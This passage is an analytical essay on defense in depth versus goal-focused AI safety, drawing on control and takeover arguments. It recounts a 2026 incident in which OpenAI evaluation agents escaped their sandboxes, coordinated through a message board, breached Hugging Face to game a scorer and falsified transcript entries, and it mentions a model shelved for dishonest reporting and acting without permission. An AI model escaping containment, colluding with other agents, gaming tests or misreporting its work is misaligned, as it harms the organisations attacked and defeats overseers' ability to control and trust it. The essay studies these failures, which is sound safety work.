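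### When one strong layer beats several weak ones

In "When is defense in depth unhelpful?", OscarD describes conditions under which adding more layers is a poor use of resources. The most important is an attacker skilled enough to get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. A company could install every consumer firewall and antivirus program on the market and still not stop a government's hackers, who may know of flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered, so it would be better off with one highly secure layer.

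Layering can also be a mistake when resources are limited. A single researcher may achieve more by learning one subject thoroughly than by dabbling in five. Some layers achieve much more than others for the same effort or money. OscarD suggests that governments early in the Covid pandemic might have done better to put more money into speeding up vaccine testing and approval than into masks, contact tracing and lockdowns. The example shows why people use weaker layers too. Nobody had a vaccine in the first months, and the other measures could slow the spread until one was ready.

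OscarD would much rather have one strong, simple argument that a superintelligence is safe than many fuzzy ones, because other people could check each step. But a strong, simple argument is hard to find.

The advice changes when a country faces several different threats. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist from making a virus, but it does nothing about a virus that jumps from bats to people. Health officials need a separate defense against that, however good the screening is.

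### Engineering a part that nobody understands

Steven Byrnes raises another objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" very smart people had ever made.

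Byrnes admires those practices but points out that they presuppose a detailed understanding of the thing being built. His colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do, and what heat, vibration and radiation it had to survive. They could model its performance from the properties of its parts, and they used the same models to work out how much redundancy it needed. They designed tests to produce many measurements, because any mismatch with the models might reveal something they had overlooked.

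Nobody can specify in advance what an AI should do if its job is to found and run an innovative company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, he couldn't have written a specification for its cloud computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business yet. Achiam had proposed hundreds of pages describing acceptable behavior in different situations. Byrnes doubts that the length would help, because an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, while "Don't do bad things" would be enough for one that obeys the spirit.

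One commenter wanted developers to aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks first, as carmakers do with vehicles. Byrnes answered that a car might work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and then fail at high speed in cold rain. He worries about how an AI will behave when it has a chance to seize power, but developers can safely test it only when it has none. He added that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, just as testing a nuclear weapon with a tenth of the yield wouldn't show whether the full-size weapon might ignite the atmosphere.

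Yet Byrnes thinks AI needs this kind of engineering, because the first AIs with a real opportunity to take over must behave well without having been tested in that situation. He suspects that the specification would have to describe an AI's motivation instead of its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write one. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky likewise discusses systems so new that their designers must invent the best practices.

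Byrnes's objection weakens the case for borrowing failure rates from nuclear plants, but it also weakens the case for relying on an AI's motivation alone. A developer who doesn't understand an AI well enough to predict its behavior can't certify its goals either. Developers can use some outside safeguards with much less understanding of the AI. For example, the check that compares two version numbers before releasing hospital software works the same way whatever happens inside the AI. Another commenter recommended Leveson's methods for a similar reason, because engineers can specify the outcomes they want to prevent without specifying everything a system should do.

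### Spies and bank tellers

Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research also thinks safety engineering is the wrong model, although he wants more layers of safeguards. He works on AI control, which involves finding safeguards that hold even if an AI is trying to defeat them. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* (2024), he writes that safety engineers mostly manage complicated machines made of parts they understand, and seldom face an opponent. An AI system may have only a few main parts, but the most important one is a mystery. He has a similar complaint about computer security, the comparison Yudkowsky prefers.

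Shlegeris thinks the nearest comparison is an organisation that worries about its own employees. A bank has to let tellers handle money, and a software company has to let programmers change its code, even though a few might steal the money or sabotage the code. More access makes employees both more useful and more dangerous. One solution is to give engineers a limited set of commands that covers their usual work. Engineers who need to do something else can use an emergency procedure, but a colleague may have to approve it first, or the team may review it at a weekly meeting. Because these cases are rare, the company can examine each one carefully.

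Developers have some advantages that employers lack. They can watch an AI constantly, so it has no time away from work to plot with others. They can stage realistic opportunities for it to misbehave and see whether it takes them. They can also train a copy to attempt a particular kind of sabotage, such as hiding a flaw in code, to measure how capable it is of that sabotage.

One disadvantage may outweigh these advantages. A company can ask a randomly chosen employee to review a colleague's work, because it is very unlikely that 90 percent of its staff are spies. But if one copy of an AI is plotting against its developer, the other copies may well be plotting too, in which case a second copy is useless as a reviewer. Shlegeris also knows of no systematic method for deciding whether protection against insiders is good enough. Companies rely on checklists, common sense and some practice attacks.

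### What the engineers can answer

Security experts also use layers of defense. The expert Yudkowsky describes hashes the passwords and also stops people from reading the file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash. Yudkowsky accepts such additions as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. The nuclear industry has to plan for intelligent opponents too. *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* describes how US regulators require power plants to withstand trained attackers who are willing to die, have inside help, and may use explosives, truck bombs, boats and cyberattacks. The regulators test this with mock commando raids.

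The mathematics of redundancy also applies to attackers to some extent. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that basic probability results from reliability research still hold in security, though they note that people often call identical backups useless against a systematic attack and doubt that varied ones are much better.

Detection makes a large difference to the sum. The table of repeated attempts assumes that an AI can fail hundreds of times without consequences, but an employer would normally dismiss a teller who tried to rob the vault. Let *d* be the chance that people notice a blocked attempt and stop the AI for good. An AI that starts afresh, with a 0.001 chance of success each time, then has this chance of ever succeeding:

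P(success before people stop it) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999*d*)

An AI that keeps what worked has to get past each of the three layers before people stop it, which gives it a better chance:

| Chance that people stop the AI after a blocked attempt | AI that starts afresh | AI that keeps what worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 77% |
| 10% | 1% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If people act on half of the blocked attempts, even the AI that learns has less than a 1 percent chance of success, however long it keeps trying. This works only if they treat a blocked attempt as a reason to stop the AI rather than as proof that the safeguards are fine. The risk of being stopped also makes a cautious AI less likely to try. Shlegeris points out that insiders usually fear being caught more than outsiders do, because they lose their access. But an AI that waits may make a single, well-prepared attempt, and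 then detection after a few failures doesn't help.

Only a very capable AI could have that much patience and foresight. AI agents did break into real organisations' systems in 2026, but present systems still have limits, and Yudkowsky accepts that confinement can work on weaker ones. Layers may therefore protect people while they are still learning how to give AIs good goals.

Good goals are also an imperfect layer of safety. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that an AI that wants exactly what people would want is far out of reach on the first try. He thinks an AI that lets people correct it may be slightly easier to build, but still considers it unworkable with the methods available. If he is right, the one layer that a goals-only approach depends on will probably fail. He would accept an AI that could perform some crucial task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion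 people. By that standard, a backup that cut the chance from 60 percent to 45 percent would make an unacceptable project acceptable.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against waiting for AI systems to find the missing solution, as some people hope they will. It predicts no clear gap between the first AIs capable of expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents, and it predicts that safety will require defense in depth instead of one brilliant idea.

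### What each side has to assume

Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely an AI with bad goals is to be able to defeat every safeguard. Let *b* be the chance that its goals are bad enough to cause a disaster unless something stops it, *u* the chance that such an AI could defeat any safeguards people have, and *r* the chance that the safeguards fail against a weaker one. Then:

Risk = b × [u + (1 − u) × r]

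Suppose *b* is 10 percent and *r* is 5 percent. If *u* is 1 percent, the safeguards cut the risk of disaster from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If *u* is 50 percent, they cut it to about 5 percent, and if *u* is 99 percent, they hardly change it.

To dismiss the safeguards, a defender of motivation-only safety has to assume that *u* is close to 1 from the moment an AI becomes dangerous, which would be plausible in a hard takeoff. The engineers have to assume that *u* stays well below 1 for long enough to matter, that people will act on the warnings they get, and that they will not use the safeguards as an excuse to switch on an AI with worse goals. If *u* is 50 percent, the safeguards halve the risk, but that benefit disappears if the developer relaxes and lets *b* double.

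The formula also supports giving priority to goals, since halving *b* halves the risk whatever *u* is. But developers have no good way to measure *b*. They can learn something about *u* and *r* by training AIs to attack the safeguards, but only for AIs as capable as those they already have.

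## What the incidents of 2026 show about goals and safeguards

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got past a series of safeguards, although nobody had asked them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called the "flag". Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research helped METR with the investigation.

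### What OpenAI assumed about isolation

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied the software they sometimes needed to install, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and trusted it.

To measure the models' full ability, the company had also switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", and used them on many training runs but not on these evaluations.

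OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the software server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but they could not identify the model. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the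 attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm in OpenAI's own systems went off. On July 20, nine days after the intrusion began, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

METR's account is the closest to an independent one, but it has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI agents read them, though they call these agents often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and says that, apart from cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope did not include how well the safeguards worked, so nearly everything known about that comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of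 root causes could take weeks or months.

### The breach as a line of holes

In Swiss cheese terms, the breach needed several weaknesses at once. The software server had undiscovered flaws, working credentials for Hugging Face accounts were on the public internet, Hugging Face's own servers had flaws, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. If any one of these had been different, the attack might have failed or ended sooner.

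Some of the holes in the safeguards had a common cause. OpenAI relied on the same server to keep agents apart and to keep them off the internet, so when the agents gained control of it, both kinds of isolation failed. The decision to measure full ability also removed several layers at once, much as the test at Chernobyl did. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since a test with them on would partly have measured the filters. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent any worse at hacking.

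The picture also fits less well because these agents were looking for holes and kept what worked. An agent that discovered something useful posted it on the board, and agents in other runs started from there, which is far more dangerous than hundreds of agents each starting afresh. On July 5 OpenAI took the server offline, and rebuilding it wiped the board. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new board. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI thinks this training, which replacing the server could not undo, probably made the idea come more easily.

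This reading suggests adding more layers that fail for different reasons, and OpenAI drew the same conclusion. It now requires high-risk agents to run behind two separate sets of network controls, and it is adding barriers that prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. The best evidence for independent layers is that Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut off their access on July 13, while OpenAI's staff still believed that their agents were contained.

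### The breach as missing feedback

Leveson's approach asks what each controller believed and what information would have corrected it. OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover that their agents were not isolated:

| Date | Who | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
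| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents scanning the internal network and using the message board during ExploitGym | The responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Intruders with administrator rights on the software server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Security staff | Strange use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

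The alarm on June 27 worked, and people traced its cause, but no one gave a command to stop the run. An analyst who only counted layers of protection would still have recorded detection as a success. On July 7 the company restarted the tests when it was unsafe to do so, because whoever restarted them had an outdated understanding of the system. The server no longer had the flaw the responders had found, but the agents still had reasons to get out and a place to look for a way to do it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

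The remedy here is to get information to people with the authority to act on it, and to decide in advance what they must do. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. A responder following the new rule would have paused them by 12:33.

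A central stop system followed in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how every research job must get permission from a service called Control Room before a model produces output. Once somebody orders a job to stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers change their own code so often that the check would not be safe there.

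Missing feedback explains why eight weeks passed between the agents' first successful escape to the internet, on May 26, and the discovery of what they had done, but not why they tried to get out.

### The breach as a failure of aims

The agents do not seem to have been trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were trying to pass the test, and part of it was probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

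The two investigations describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI's technical report presents the agents as cheats looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted their flags days earlier.

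This is proxy gaming on a larger scale than the boat that went in circles. It also resembles what the Friendly AI writers expected of restraints. In May, OpenAI had accidentally given an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent spent a long time looking for a way to finish, then tried to attack the software server because the sandbox was preventing it from completing the task.

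Training had rewarded such behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no button for that. The agent took control of the whole machine, changed the time and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that such behavior had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

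Many agents understood they were doing something wrong. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on to get the solution. Another stopped over the same worry, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating this as permission. A few refused. One of them called the attack "clearly unethical" and left the board alone, and others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

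The models' scruples worked as a safeguard, but a weak one under pressure from other agents. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack. Yet METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part. Testing agents one at a time would have revealed very little about that rate.

OpenAI has begun to change its training to correct its agents' goals. Its graders will increasingly judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. New exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority.

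One experiment makes it harder to separate an AI's goals from the effects of its surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The attack rate could fall by a factor of more than a hundred, even though the models were the same. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. If the same reduction had applied in July, which is a crude assumption, about seven of the 700 attackers would still have remained, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

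A model content to fail an impossible test would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. This supports the Friendly AI writers' emphasis on goals. But OpenAI was strengthening the wrong habits without realising it, and learned how far they had spread only when it later read the models' reasoning. Developers therefore need monitoring to find out that an AI's goals are wrong before they can correct them. OpenAI's staff could also have stopped the runs in June without understanding the models' aims.

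That gives some weight to OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is easier to meet than it sounds, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident and the agents wrote openly about their plans. Some agents were learning to falsify records, however. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small and, as far as it could tell, aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record, but a monitor that relies on an agent's transcript can be misled when the agent falsifies it.

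### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's first large response was to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments. OpenAI announced on August 18 that many other jobs involving its next model, Astra, would wait until they could move to more secure systems. OpenAI had handled an earlier case similarly. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for very long tasks, after failures that the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access once it had improved both the model's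 alignment and the monitoring.

Isolation failed again on September 20, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said a monitor caught it this time, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

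Both escapes got through the sandbox, but during the second a working monitor gave a warning and people were prepared to act on it, which is how defense in depth should work. A defender of motivation-only safety could reply that a model found a way out of a supposedly hardened system within two months, and that a more capable one might have kept its intentions out of its reasoning.

OpenAI also acted on evidence about a model's goals. In late September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told the newspaper that this case was separate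 from that of the models whose training it had paused.

Critics of layered safeguards worry that developers will use them as an excuse to release AIs with worse goals. In this case, OpenAI had just strengthened its safeguards and still rejected the model. But this is only one decision, and it was not purely altruistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

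### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

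Each case would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what that involves. Developers would repair faulty exercises and penalise models for hacking their tests. They would use their own models to attack the sandboxes, and store transcripts where no agent can alter them. Live monitors could pause a run before it caused harm. OpenAI would also keep a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders, so that training doesn't undermine monitoring by teaching the model to hide its plans.

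The proposal also changes who can stop a run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and each senior reviewer has a veto. In June, on-call staff saw the agents' activity, but the run continued. Under the proposal, one unconvinced senior reviewer could halt a run like that. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens after employees or customers start using the model.

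ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The article also says that the Hugging Face breach set off a wave of admissions about similar cases, including the hacking of an Australian government website, and that California is suing OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control. If the allegation is even roughly right, the few well-documented cases may not be typical of the rest.

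By November OpenAI was describing its approach as defense in depth with four layers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it writes of the research stage, "We cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm," so during training it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once people use a model for practical work. This shift is hard to avoid, because an assistant that can't reach anyone's files or the internet isn't much use. But some of the outside restraints become looser just as the model gets more opportunities to do damage, so safety then depends more on the model's goals.

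On December 1, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. They want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as people come to trust safety techniques more. Their argument directly contradicts the view that good motivations are enough to make an AI safe, but it concerns future systems, and the July breach can't settle it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misread their own test, got in each other's way and wrote down their plans. But OpenAI says that monitoring is already becoming harder as its models become more capable.
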